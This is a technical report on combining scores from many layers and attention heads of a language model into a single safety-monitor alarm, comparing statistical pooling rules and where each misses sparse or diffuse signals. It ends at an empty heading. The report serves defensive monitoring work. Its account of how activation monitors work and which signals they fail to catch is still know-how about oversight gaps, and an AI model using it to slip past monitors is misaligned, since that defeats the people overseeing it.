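# Combining evidence from many layers and heads into a single safety alarm

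## Layers, heads and the problem of a single alarm

Companies that run large language models often attach monitors to them. A monitor is a separate program, usually much smaller than the model, that checks each input or answer and raises an alarm when something looks harmful, such as a request for help with a crime or an instruction to the model that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Some monitors use only the text. Others use the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to answer. Activations can reveal things that the text does not, and reading them adds little computation because the model has to compute them anyway.

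A network computes activations in hundreds or thousands of places, and a detector can turn each one into a score. The scores will conflict, but the person running the monitor needs a single decision about whether to raise an alarm. A pooling rule is the function that combines all the scores for an input into one pooled score. It can be as simple as taking the mean or the maximum. It can also be a statistical formula for combining evidence or, with enough labelled data, a weighted combination with a learned weight for each score. Different rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same scores.

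### Where a monitor can read

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack using a residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

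Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write the stream entering the next layer as hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ, where hₗ is the stream entering layer l, aₗ is the output of the attention part and mₗ is the output of the MLP.

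The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give each token in the text so far, then copies a weighted mix of their information into the current token. Elhage and colleagues show that the output of the attention part is exactly the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so a monitor can read each head on its own without approximation.

A language model can have thousands of heads for a monitor to read. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120, and the largest has 126 layers of 128, or 16,128. A monitor can also read the residual stream after each layer. Convolutional networks, an older design of image classifier, have channels instead of heads. Each channel maps where a pattern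 occurs in the image. In this report, a *component* is any of these that the monitor reads separately.

A detector that uses only the best component can miss much of what it would catch by combining several. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) tested a similar choice on image classifiers in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, where the task was to spot pictures unlike those in the training data. At a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary pictures, their detector caught an average of 64.7% of the foreign ones using the best of the late layers they tried, and 96.4% using them all.

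### From activations to a score

A component score is the number a detector gives one component on one input, where a higher number is more suspicious. There are two common ways to get one.

The first is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A researcher runs harmful and harmless examples through the model, records the activations of one component, and fits the classifier to separate the two groups. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, do this at every layer of nine language models. They take a layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, subtract each number's average over the training examples, and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically is from that average. Then they fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. Sim and Park treat safe as positive, so flipping the sign of the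 total gives a score that rises with suspicion. The same method works for a single head.

Probes need labelled examples of harm, and for a harm that nobody has yet seen there are none. An anomaly score does without them. It needs only clean data, inputs that are harmless or that the operator assumes to be harmless, and it measures how far a new input's activations lie from theirs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compute the average activations of each layer over a trusted set, along with their covariance, which records how the numbers vary together. Their score for a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from that average. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper whose datasets they adapted, gives the formula:

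√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new vector, μ the clean average and Σ the covariance. Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to departures from the average in directions where clean inputs hardly vary. If x is a single number, the formula gives its distance from the average in standard deviations. Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which compares the density of clean data around the new point with the density around its neighbours. Because such scores don't use labels, they respond to anything unusual, including a harmless request in a rare language.

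A few scores need no fitting. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), for example, computes the entropy of each head's attention, which measures how widely the head spreads its weight over the text. This gives one number per head directly from the model.

### Why raw scores do not add up

Suppose a monitor reads two components. On clean data, the first averages about 200 with a standard deviation of 40, and the second averages about 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new input scores 210 on the first and 5 on the second. The total of 215 looks ordinary because it is only 13 above the usual total, and the first component alone often varies by more than that. But the second score is six standard deviations above its average, which should almost never happen with clean inputs. Adding the raw scores hides the only evidence that the input is unusual.

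Gaps like this are to be expected in transformers because every layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream's norm (the length of the vector) tends to grow with depth. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, but estimates of the amount vary widely. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the range of layers it analysed. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which measures from the token vectors at the bottom to the final layers, reports growth of "several orders of magnitude" in many models. In either case, a plain distance from the clean average will tend to be largest in the late layers, whether or not those layers contain any sign of harm.

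Probes have the same problem. Sim and Park standardise the inputs to each probe, but each layer's probe has its own weights, so the output scores are not necessarily on a common scale.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) provides one direct measurement of how much worse a detector can perform when it ignores differences in scale between heads. Kawasaki and Lee try to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in the data a model reads. They give each head a focus score, which is the attention it pays to the user's instruction divided by its total attention to the instruction and the data. An earlier method, Attention Tracker, averages the raw focus scores of selected heads. Kawasaki and Lee instead weight every head by the difference between its average scores under attack and on harmless inputs, divided by its variance (the standard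 deviation squared, here summed over the two groups). When they removed the division, leaving each head's scale uncorrected, the average AUROC over four test sets fell from 0.85 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Most of that fall comes from one test set of attacks on an email assistant, where the figure went from 0.86 to 0.31, which is worse than guessing. On the other three test sets it fell by 0.05 to 0.10. The comparison covers one model and a very small training set, so the exact sizes of these drops are not very reliable, but the arithmetic does predict a drop.

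The simplest fix is to standardise each component's score by subtracting its average on clean data and dividing by its standard deviation on the same data. The scores of 210 and 5 become 0.25 and 6, so the second component now stands out, as it should.

The other repair is to turn each score into a p-value, the probability that a clean input would score at least as high. A monitor can estimate this by ranking the new score against stored clean scores from the same component. If it has stored 999 clean scores and 4 of them are at least as high as the new one, the estimated p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. The added ones keep the estimate from being zero. When the clean inputs are held out from everything else, statisticians call the result a conformal p-value. On clean inputs, a continuous score's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the component's original scale. Haroush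 and colleagues say they convert every channel before pooling for this reason. They convert again after merging the channels of each layer, because otherwise the layers with the most channels would dominate the total.

Whether standardising or p-values work better depends on the tails of the clean score distributions. Standardising treats a score six standard deviations above the mean as equally unusual for every component, but some components produce extreme scores on clean inputs fairly often. P-values account for this difference, but they can't distinguish between scores above the highest clean score. With 999 clean scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a component just above the highest clean score and one far above it both get 0.001. This discards useful information when all the evidence is in one or two extreme scores.

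Neither repair settles which direction is suspicious. Haroush and colleagues treat unusually low and unusually high channel values as equally suspicious. Attention Tracker, by contrast, keeps only heads whose focus on the user's instruction drops under attack. Kawasaki and Lee found that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of models that use tools over several steps, focus rose in 41.7% of the heads of Qwen2-1.5B, the only model they examined this way. Attention Tracker discards all of those heads.

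### False alarms, detections and thresholds

In statistical terms, the monitor tests the global null hypothesis that no component carries a signal and the input is clean. Raising the alarm means rejecting that hypothesis.

Giving each component its own alarm would be simpler, but it would produce too many false alarms. If each of 1,024 heads has a 5% chance of going off on a clean input, about 51 will go off on average, and practically every clean input will set off at least one. The operator therefore pools the scores and applies a single threshold to the result.

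Suppose an operator has pooled scores for 1,000 clean inputs and 100 harmful ones. With the threshold set at 3, the alarm goes off for 50 of the clean inputs and 72 of the harmful ones. The false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs that raise the alarm, is 5%, and the detection rate, the share of harmful inputs that raise it, is 72%. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% (10 clean inputs) and the detection rate to 51% (51 harmful inputs). Any choice of threshold trades detections against false alarms, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

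The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random clean one. In the example, there are 100,000 ways to pair a harmful input with a clean one; if the harmful input scores higher in 93,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. This is useful for comparing methods, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. If 1,000 of a million inputs are harmful, a 5% false-alarm rate produces almost 50,000 false alarms, so only strict thresholds are practical. Differences between methods can be much larger at these thresholds than in AUROC. Sim and Park found that combining layers improved AUROC by only 0.014 over the best single layer, but raised the detection rate at 3% false alarms by 7.9 percentage points.

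### Sparse and diffuse signals

The 1,024 heads form a 32-by-32 grid, and each has a standardised score. On a clean input, the scores vary slightly and at random. A sparse signal makes a few scores very large, say five, while the rest vary as before. A diffuse signal raises every score slightly, too little to notice in any one head, so it can be detected only by combining scores across the whole grid.

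Some arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Assume that the lamps flicker independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of all 1,024 then has a standard deviation of only 1/32, about 0.03. Brighten every lamp by 0.2 and the mean moves by more than six of its standard deviations, which is unmistakable, while the brightest lamp, typically a little above 3 on a clean input, hardly changes. Now brighten five lamps by 5 each and leave the others alone. The mean rises by 0.024, less than one standard deviation, and a monitor that used it would usually miss the signal. The brightest lamp jumps to around 6. (Real heads are not independent, since later layers read what earlier ones wrote, and the mean is then less steady than this suggests.)

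A signal can look concentrated or widespread depending on which components the monitor reads. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model gives a correct answer and then drops it because the user objects. They trained a probe on every layer and every head of Google's Gemma-3-4B. The signal appeared in nearly every layer of the residual stream, with accuracy already high in the early layers and peaking at 99.6% at layer 15. Among the heads, only a small subset, mostly in the middle layers, had high accuracy. This pattern is unsurprising in a transformer, because whatever a few heads write into the residual stream remains there for later layers to read. The residual-stream signal differs from a textbook diffuse signal because it was strong in the layers that carried it, and almost any combining rule can easily detect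 a signal that is both strong and widespread.

The hard cases are those in which the signal is rare or faint. At a fixed false-alarm rate, no single pooling rule is best at detecting harmful inputs in every setting. Haroush and colleagues cite a 1954 result by the statistician Allan Birnbaum that, without knowing what the abnormal inputs look like, nobody can design a test that is the most powerful against all of them, and that each reasonable method is the best in some setting. The best rule depends on how many components carry the signal, how strongly they carry it, how correlated their noise is, and whether the operator has examples of harm to learn from or only clean data.

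## How the main pooling rules work

Let m be the number of components, zᵢ the standardised score of component i, and pᵢ its p-value. The pooling rules differ mainly in how much one extreme score counts compared with many slightly raised ones.

To compare the rules, suppose a monitor reads 100 components and the operator accepts a 1% false-alarm rate. On clean inputs, each zᵢ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the components are independent. In the sparse case, a harmful input raises one component by 5 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. In the diffuse case, it raises all 100 by 0.3. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, and correlation between components can move the true false-alarm rate far from 1%.

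If the clean distribution is normal, z and p carry the same information, since z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (Cousins, 2007) gives a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ for a z of 5. Real detector scores are often not normal. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 detectors through their p-values because standardising leaves any skew or multiple peaks in place. The shape of the distribution matters less for an average over 100 components, which smooths out most irregularities, than for a maximum, whose false-alarm rate depends entirely on how often clean scores are extreme.

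All the thresholds below assume that the p-values are valid. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it is c or less is at most c, for any c.

### The mean and Stouffer's sum

The simplest pooled score is the mean of the z-scores. On clean inputs, the sum of m independent z-scores has a standard deviation of √m, so dividing the sum by √m gives a number with a standard deviation of 1 for any m:

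S = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) / √m

This is Stouffer's rule. S is √m times the mean, so the two rank inputs identically and, with matching thresholds, raise the same alarms. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his co-authors introduced the rule in 1949 in *The American Soldier*. Cousins traces it to an "obscure footnote" that adds three z-scores and divides by √3 to test whether soldiers with a better attitude had a better chance of promotion.

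The threshold is 2.326, which a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1%. In the sparse case, the shift of 5 adds only 5/√100 = 0.5 to S, so S crosses the threshold only when noise adds more than 1.826, which happens about 3% of the time. In the diffuse case, the hundred shifts of 0.3 add 30/√100 = 3 to S, which raises the detection rate to 75%.

The other 99 components contribute only noise, which dilutes the single spike. A lone component would need a shift of about 23 for a 50% chance of detection. The dilution gets worse as the monitor reads more of the network. With the 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B, a shift of 5 in one head moves S by 0.16, and the detection rate is 1.5%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

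Low scores also cancel high ones. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) gives the extreme example of two tests with p-values of 0 and 1, which Stouffer's method combines into a p-value of 0.5.

In the diffuse case, though, no rule with a 1% false-alarm rate can do better than Stouffer's 75%. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show that Stouffer's rule is the most powerful test when every score is normal and shifts by the same amount.

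A weighted version multiplies each zᵢ by a weight wᵢ and divides the sum by √(Σwᵢ²). In the sparse case, most of the difficulty comes from not knowing which component will carry the signal. If the operator knew and gave that component all the weight, the detection rate would rise from 3% to 99.6%.

### The maximum

The maximum rule uses the largest z-score, or equivalently the smallest p-value. Its threshold has to account for the number of components, because each one gives a clean input another chance to trigger a false alarm. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, give the chance of at least one false alarm among m independent layers as 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, where α is the false alarm rate for each layer. With 100 independent components and α = 1%, the chance is 63%.

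The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of components and raises the alarm if

min pᵢ ≤ α/m

In the example, some component must have a p-value of at most 0.0001, which means a z-score of at least 3.719. In 1931, the statistician L. H. C. Tippett proposed a slightly looser cut-off, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is exact for independent tests. Here it is 0.0001005, so the choice hardly matters. Bonferroni's cut-off has the advantage of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below α however the components are correlated.

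A component shifted by 5 averages 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold of 3.719, so the alarm goes off about 90% of the time. In the diffuse case, the shift of 0.3 raises each component's chance of crossing the threshold from 0.0001 to about 0.0003, which gives a detection rate of 3% over 100 components.

The maximum rule uses only the top score, so it can miss a signal spread across many components. Suppose all 100 components score exactly 3.5 on an input. On a clean input, any one component would score that high only about once in 4,000 times, so a hundred such scores together would be overwhelming evidence. Stouffer's S is 35, but the maximum is 3.5, which is below the threshold, so the maximum rule raises no alarm. To detect half of all diffuse signals, the maximum rule requires a shift of about 1.26 in each component, compared with 0.23 for Stouffer's rule.

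The maximum's threshold also rises with the number of components, m, but slowly, roughly as √(2 log m). It is 2.326 for one component, 3.719 for 100 and about 4.27 for 1,024. At 1,024 heads, the maximum still detects 77% of single spikes of size 5.

Tippett's method seems more useful for a monitor looking for a lone spike than Heard and Rubin-Delanchy suggest. They call it "very difficult to justify in practice", and the situation in which they prove it optimal is contrived, because it requires all the other p-values to be draws cut off at the smallest one. But if the size of the spike is known to be μ and every position is equally likely, the best possible test averages exp(μzᵢ − μ²/2) over the components. With μ = 5, a lead of 1 over the next-highest score makes the top component's term about 148 times the runner-up's. The average is then almost entirely the top term, so the maximum score,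 which is what Tippett's method uses, comes close to the best test.

### Fisher's sum of logarithms

Ronald Fisher's rule adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

Fisher's method appeared in the 1932 edition of his *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, and Karl Pearson proposed the same test independently in 1933. Fisher meant it for sets of tests where "few or none can be claimed individually as significant" (quoted in Cousins), although the results look improbable together.

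On a clean input, each term −2 ln pᵢ has a mean of 2 and follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of two squared standard normal variables. The sum of 100 terms follows a chi-squared distribution with 200 degrees of freedom. It has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, and it exceeds 249.4 with probability 1%.

A component at exactly z = 5 contributes 30.1 to the sum, 28 more than a typical clean component. That brings the total to about 228, below the alarm threshold of 249.4. The component would have to score about 6.8 for an even chance of an alarm. But its score varies around 5, and the sum of the other 99 terms varies too. Averaging over both sources of variation gives a detection rate of 18%.

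In the diffuse case, the average term rises from 2 to about 2.6. The sum is then typically 260, with a standard deviation of 24, and it crosses the threshold about 66% of the time.

Fisher's rule falls between the other two because it sums the logarithms of the p-values. *Unification of Rare/Weak Detection Models…* (Kipnis, 2021) shows that −2 ln p grows roughly like z² when z is large. Raising a score from 2.5 to 5 therefore doubles its contribution to Stouffer's sum but triples its contribution to Fisher's, from 10.2 to 30.1. A spike of 5 raises Stouffer's pooled score by 0.5 standard deviations of its noise and Fisher's by 1.4. Every component still counts in Fisher's rule, so a hundred small shifts add up almost as well as they do in Stouffer's sum.

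Fisher's rule falls between the mean and the maximum, but it can detect more than either. Suppose 10 of the 100 components shift by 2 each. Fisher's rule detects about 72% of such inputs, compared with 37% for Stouffer's rule and 36% for the maximum. The signal is too concentrated for the mean, and no single component stands out enough for the maximum. Simulations in *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness* (2021) show the same kind of crossover. With independent tests, the smallest p-value had more power than Fisher's rule when 5% of the tests carried a signal (0.71 against 0.64), but less when 10% did (0.81 against 0.99).

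The type of score can also favor Fisher's rule. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy prove that it is optimal for exponentially distributed quantities, such as waiting times, that become larger when the null hypothesis fails. As a rule of thumb, they suggest Fisher for positive data that grow under the alternative, and Stouffer (or a close relative) for roughly normal data. Many anomaly scores are distances from clean data, so they fit the Fisher case better. This is only a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the signal reaches every component.

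### Simes's rule

R. J. Simes published a refinement of Bonferroni's test in 1986. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, write p₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest, and compute

min over k of m·p₍ₖ₎ / k

The alarm goes off if the result is at most α. For k = 1, this is Bonferroni's condition, so Simes's rule raises every alarm that Bonferroni's does, and it can raise others. In the example, it is enough for two p-values to be at most 0.0002, ten to be at most 0.001, or all hundred to be at most 0.01. The input on which every component scores 3.5 now sets off the alarm easily, since all its p-values are about 0.00023.

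The extra ways Simes's rule can trigger the alarm rarely help against the diffuse signal in the example, because they require several scores that are already quite extreme. Ten p-values below 0.001 would trigger the alarm, but when every component is shifted by 0.3, the expected number below 0.001 is only 0.26. Simes's rule detects about 90% of the sparse cases and 3% of the diffuse ones, practically the same as the maximum.

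Haroush and colleagues use both Fisher's and Simes's rules inside image classifiers. They recommend Simes's rule for sparse signals because its result comes from a single p-value in the sorted list. They also warn that components without a signal weaken both rules, by adding noise to Fisher's sum and increasing the multiplier m in Simes's formula.

*The p-filter* (2015) explains that Simes's test raises an alarm exactly when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way of controlling the false discovery rate, would flag at least one component. For independent p-values, the test's false-alarm rate is exactly α. Correlation can change that rate, and *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) describes the general question for two-sided tests on correlated normal scores as still open.

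### Higher criticism

The statistician John Tukey introduced higher criticism in class notes at Princeton in 1976, with a story that Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to test the count itself:

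√m × (fraction significant at level t − t) / √(t(1 − t))

For the psychologist, this is −0.44. Tukey suggested that a value of 2 or more would mean something.

Tukey fixed t at 0.05. Donoho and Jin instead take the largest value over a range of levels, usually up to one half. Since the fraction only changes at an observed p-value, the maximum can be written as

HC = max over k of √m × (k/m − p₍ₖ₎) / √(p₍ₖ₎(1 − p₍ₖ₎))

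A high HC means that more p-values fall below some level than chance would produce, and nobody has to choose that level in advance. The rule is meant for signals too rare to move the mean and too weak to stand out as a maximum. Donoho and Jin prove that no test does better on such signals when m is very large.

But with 100 components and a 1% false-alarm rate, higher criticism behaves very nearly like the maximum. In the diffuse case, the clearest excess is around t = 0.3, where about 41 components are significant instead of the expected 30. That gives an HC of about 2.4, which would be convincing by Tukey's standard, but the threshold here is about 10. The threshold is this high because of the smallest p-value. On clean inputs, the k = 1 term alone exceeds a large value x with probability about 1/x², so it exceeds 10 about 1% of the time. It reaches 10 when the smallest p-value is about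 0.0001, which is also Bonferroni's cut-off. Higher criticism detects about 90% of the sparse cases and between 3% and 4% of the diffuse ones.

Donoho and Jin noticed the heavy tail and proposed a variant that skips terms whose p-value is 1/m or less, which they found "quite valuable" in samples of moderate size. The variant would not suit a monitor that has to detect a lone spike. With 100 components, it skips every term with a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a component with a p-value of 3 in 10 million only adds one to the count of significant tests, just as a barely significant component would.

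### The Cauchy combination

The newest of these rules is from Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*. They wanted a test for genetic studies, which combine the p-values of many correlated variants and repeat the exercise for tens of thousands of genes, too often for simulation to be practical. With equal weights, their pooled score is

T = (1/m) × Σ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

and its p-value is approximately 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 31.8.

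The tangent turns a clean p-value into a variable with the standard Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has such heavy tails that it has no mean. Liu and Xie chose it because the average of independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them. The average of identical copies also has this distribution, so the threshold is the same whether the components are independent or exact duplicates. Liu and Xie prove that this threshold remains approximately right for levels of dependence between these two extremes, provided that each pair of scores is jointly normal and the threshold is strict.

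For a small p-value, the tangent is close to 1/(πp). A single component can raise T to 31.8 by itself if its p-value is about 0.0001, which is again Bonferroni's cut-off. A component at z = 5 adds over a million to the sum, or about 11,000 to the average. The detection rates are close to the maximum's, at about 90% in the sparse case and between 3% and 4% in the diffuse one. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under some conditions, the rule is at least as powerful as the smallest p-value as the number of tests grows.

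The Cauchy rule's weakness is its handling of p-values near 1. Because the tangent is symmetric, a p-value of 0.9999 contributes −3,183, which cancels the contribution of a p-value of 0.0001 elsewhere. *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025) addresses this by truncating p-values above a fixed cut-off. In simulations with one-sided p-values, *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) found the plain Cauchy rule less powerful than a rule based on the Pareto distribution, especially when extreme scores tended to occur together. When only high scores are suspicious, the p-values are one-sided, so an operator has little reason to use the untruncated form.

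### How steeply small p-values count

Stouffer's, Fisher's and the Cauchy rule all transform each p-value and add up the results, and they differ only in the transformation. When a p-value falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its z-score in Stouffer's rule rises by 60%, from 2.33 to 3.72. Its term in Fisher's rule doubles, from 9.2 to 18.4, and its Cauchy term grows a hundredfold, from 32 to 3,183. The steeper the transformation, the more the largest term dominates the sum and the closer the rule comes to a maximum. Adding the raw p-values, a method that Edgington proposed in 1972, is even further from a maximum than Stouffer's rule. No p-value can fall more than 0.5 below its average on clean inputs, so a single spike, however strong, can lower the sum of 100 p-values by only 0.17 standard deviations.

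Futschik, Taus and Zehetmayer (2017), in *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis*, measured how badly each rule can do when nobody knows how widely the signal is spread. They simulated 10 independent tests and shifted k of them by 3/√k each, which keeps the total strength of the signal constant. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the lowest detection rate over all values of k was 24% for Stouffer's rule, 41% for Bonferroni, 44% for Simes, 49% for Fisher and 53% for higher criticism. With 1,000 tests and the same total strength, all five rates were between 9% and 15%.

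Futschik and colleagues' own omnibus test did best, with 63% for 10 tests and 23% for 1,000. For every k, it adds up the logarithms of the k smallest p-values, then takes whichever partial sum would be most unusual on clean data. In effect, it runs Fisher's rule on the most suspicious components without fixing their number beforehand. Its threshold has no simple formula, so they find it by simulation.

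They also tried shifting the tests without a signal in the wrong direction, so that their p-values tended to be high. This greatly reduced the power of Fisher's and Stouffer's rules when few tests carried a signal. With one signal among 10 tests, the power of Fisher's rule was more than 70 percentage points below that of the omnibus test in some settings. The power of Bonferroni's rule hardly changed. Attention heads can plausibly produce this pattern, since an attack raises some heads' scores and lowers others'. An operator who pools one-sided scores with a sum should check for it.

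### Too little clean data

The formulas assume exact p-values, but a p-value that comes from ranking a score against 999 stored clean scores cannot be below 0.001. Bonferroni's rule for 100 components needs a p-value of 0.0001 or lower, so it cannot trigger an alarm with fewer than 9,999 clean scores per component. Simes's rule can trigger one with 999, but only if at least ten components have low p-values together, for example ten at 0.001 or twenty at 0.002. Fisher's rule still works, but the spike adds only 13.8 to its sum instead of 30.1.

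High p-values can also hide a harmful input. A score below all 999 stored ones gets a p-value of exactly 1, which makes the Cauchy term minus infinity, and the z-score too if the operator computes it from the p-value. A clean component gets a p-value of 1 once in 1,000 inputs, so with 100 independent components, about one clean input in ten will have at least one such component. A harmful input with just one would not raise the alarm, whatever the other 99 components showed. Capping the p-values slightly below 1 prevents the infinity, but under the Cauchy rule the cap must be well below 1 to stop one component from cancelling real evidence.

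The operator can use the maximum without computing p-values if the components' standardised scores have similar tails. The operator takes the largest z-score for each held-out clean input and sets the threshold at the level that 1% of these maxima exceed. A few thousand clean inputs are enough for a reasonable estimate, and scores above the highest clean score still differ in size.

The table gives the rules' thresholds and detection rates for the 100-component example, assuming exact p-values.

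| Rule | Pooled score | Alarm at 1% false alarms | One component shifted by 5 | All 100 shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, Stouffer | Σzᵢ / √m | above 2.326 | 3% | 75% |
| Maximum, Bonferroni | max zᵢ | above 3.719 | 90% | 3% |
| Fisher | −2 Σ ln pᵢ | above 249.4 | 18% | 66% |
| Simes | min m·p₍ₖ₎/k | at most 0.01 | 90% | 3% |
| Higher criticism | max √m (k/m − p₍ₖ₎) / √(p₍ₖ₎(1 − p₍ₖ₎)) | above about 10 | 90% | 3–4% |
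| Cauchy | mean of tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π) | above 31.8 | 90% | 3–4% |

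## Theory: which rule detects a sparse signal and which a diffuse one

On the 100-component monitor, Stouffer's rule did best on the diffuse signal and worst on the lone spike. Birnbaum (1954) proved in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance* that no rule avoids this kind of trade-off, so the choice of rule should depend on the kinds of tests being combined.

Two components are enough to show why. Plot each input as a point in a square, with its two p-values as coordinates. Clean inputs spread evenly over the square, so a rule with a 10% false-alarm rate raises the alarm in a region that covers exactly 10% of it. For the maximum, that region is two thin strips where one p-value or the other is below 0.051. For Stouffer's rule, it extends out from the corner where both are low. An input with p-values of 0.04 and 0.9 sets off only the maximum, and one with 0.15 and 0.15 sets off only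 Stouffer's rule. To cover both points at the same false-alarm rate, a rule has to give up area elsewhere and miss any harmful inputs that fall there. The best region for a known kind of harm consists of the points where that harm is most common relative to clean inputs, so different kinds of harm usually have different best regions.

Birnbaum also found that every reasonable rule is the best against some signal, but this is weak support for any particular rule. Owen (2009) explains in *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited* that "reasonable" only means that lowering a p-value can never switch the alarm off, and that the signal may be very unrealistic. For normal scores, a rule must meet a stricter requirement: if two inputs raise no alarm, the average of their scores must not raise one either. A voting rule that needs at least two components above some cut-off violates this. With a cut-off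 of 2, the scores (3.8, 1) and (1, 3.8) get one vote each, but their average, (2.4, 2.4), gets two. So for independent normal scores, some other rule has the same false-alarm rate as the vote, detects every signal at least as often, and detects some more often. Simes's rule and higher criticism check several such counts at once and also violate the requirement, so they can be optimal, if at all, only in the limit of many components.

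### How faint a sparse signal can be

If no rule is best everywhere, it still helps to know which signals any rule could detect. The standard model comes from the mathematician Yuri Ingster and from Donoho and Jin. It has m independent components with standard normal scores. On a harmful input, about m^(1−β) of them, in unknown positions, shift upward by

μ = √(2r log m)

where log is the natural logarithm. The exponent β measures sparsity: at β = 1 a single component carries the signal, and at β = 1/2 about √m of them do. The number r measures strength. The highest of m clean scores is typically near √(2 log m), so at r = 1 a shifted component stands level with the clean maximum, and at smaller r it usually hides among the clean scores.

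As m grows, a sharp boundary separates the signals that a test can detect from those that no test can:

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Below the boundary, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed harmful inputs add up to nearly 1 for every possible test, so an operator could do about as well by ignoring the scores and raising the alarm at random. Above it, the likelihood ratio test brings both error rates toward zero, but an operator must know β and r to compute it.

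Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so √(2 log m) is 3.72. With β = 0.6, the signal is in 16 heads and the boundary is at a shift of 1.18. With β = 0.8, the signal is in only 4 heads and the boundary rises to 2.06.

### Why higher criticism reaches the boundary

Donoho and Jin prove that the error rates of higher criticism also tend to zero whenever r exceeds the boundary, although the rule uses neither β nor r. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) gives an example in which 1,000 of a million components shift by 2. Across 100 simulated clean inputs and 100 simulated harmful ones, the higher criticism values of the two groups were well separated.

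The signal is easiest to detect among moderately high scores, around 3.5. About 22,750 clean components score above 2, with a standard deviation of 149. The signal adds 477, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations. Only about 233 clean components score above 3.5, with a standard deviation of 15, and the signal adds 67, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. An alarm based on the maximum score needs a threshold of 5.6 for a 1% false-alarm rate. The signal puts only 0.15 components above that on average, so this alarm would detect about 15% of these inputs.

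The same count gives the boundary in general. Above a level of √(2q log m) there are roughly m^(1−q) clean components, and chance moves that number by about its square root. For q above r, the signal adds roughly m^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). The excess stands out if

1 − β − (√q − √r)² > (1 − q)/2

When r is at most 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, which sets the level at twice the shift, and the condition becomes r > β − 1/2. Clean scores almost never go beyond q = 1, so a higher level has no benefit. When r is above 1/4, the best choice is therefore q = 1, and the condition becomes r > (1 − √(1 − β))². These two conditions give the two pieces of the boundary.

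Higher criticism computes the excess at every level and keeps the largest, so the best level need not be known in advance. Searching over levels weakens detection only slightly when m is large, because neighbouring levels share most of their components. On clean inputs the largest excess grows only like √(2 log log m), while a detectable signal's excess grows like a power of m.

### Where the other rules fall short

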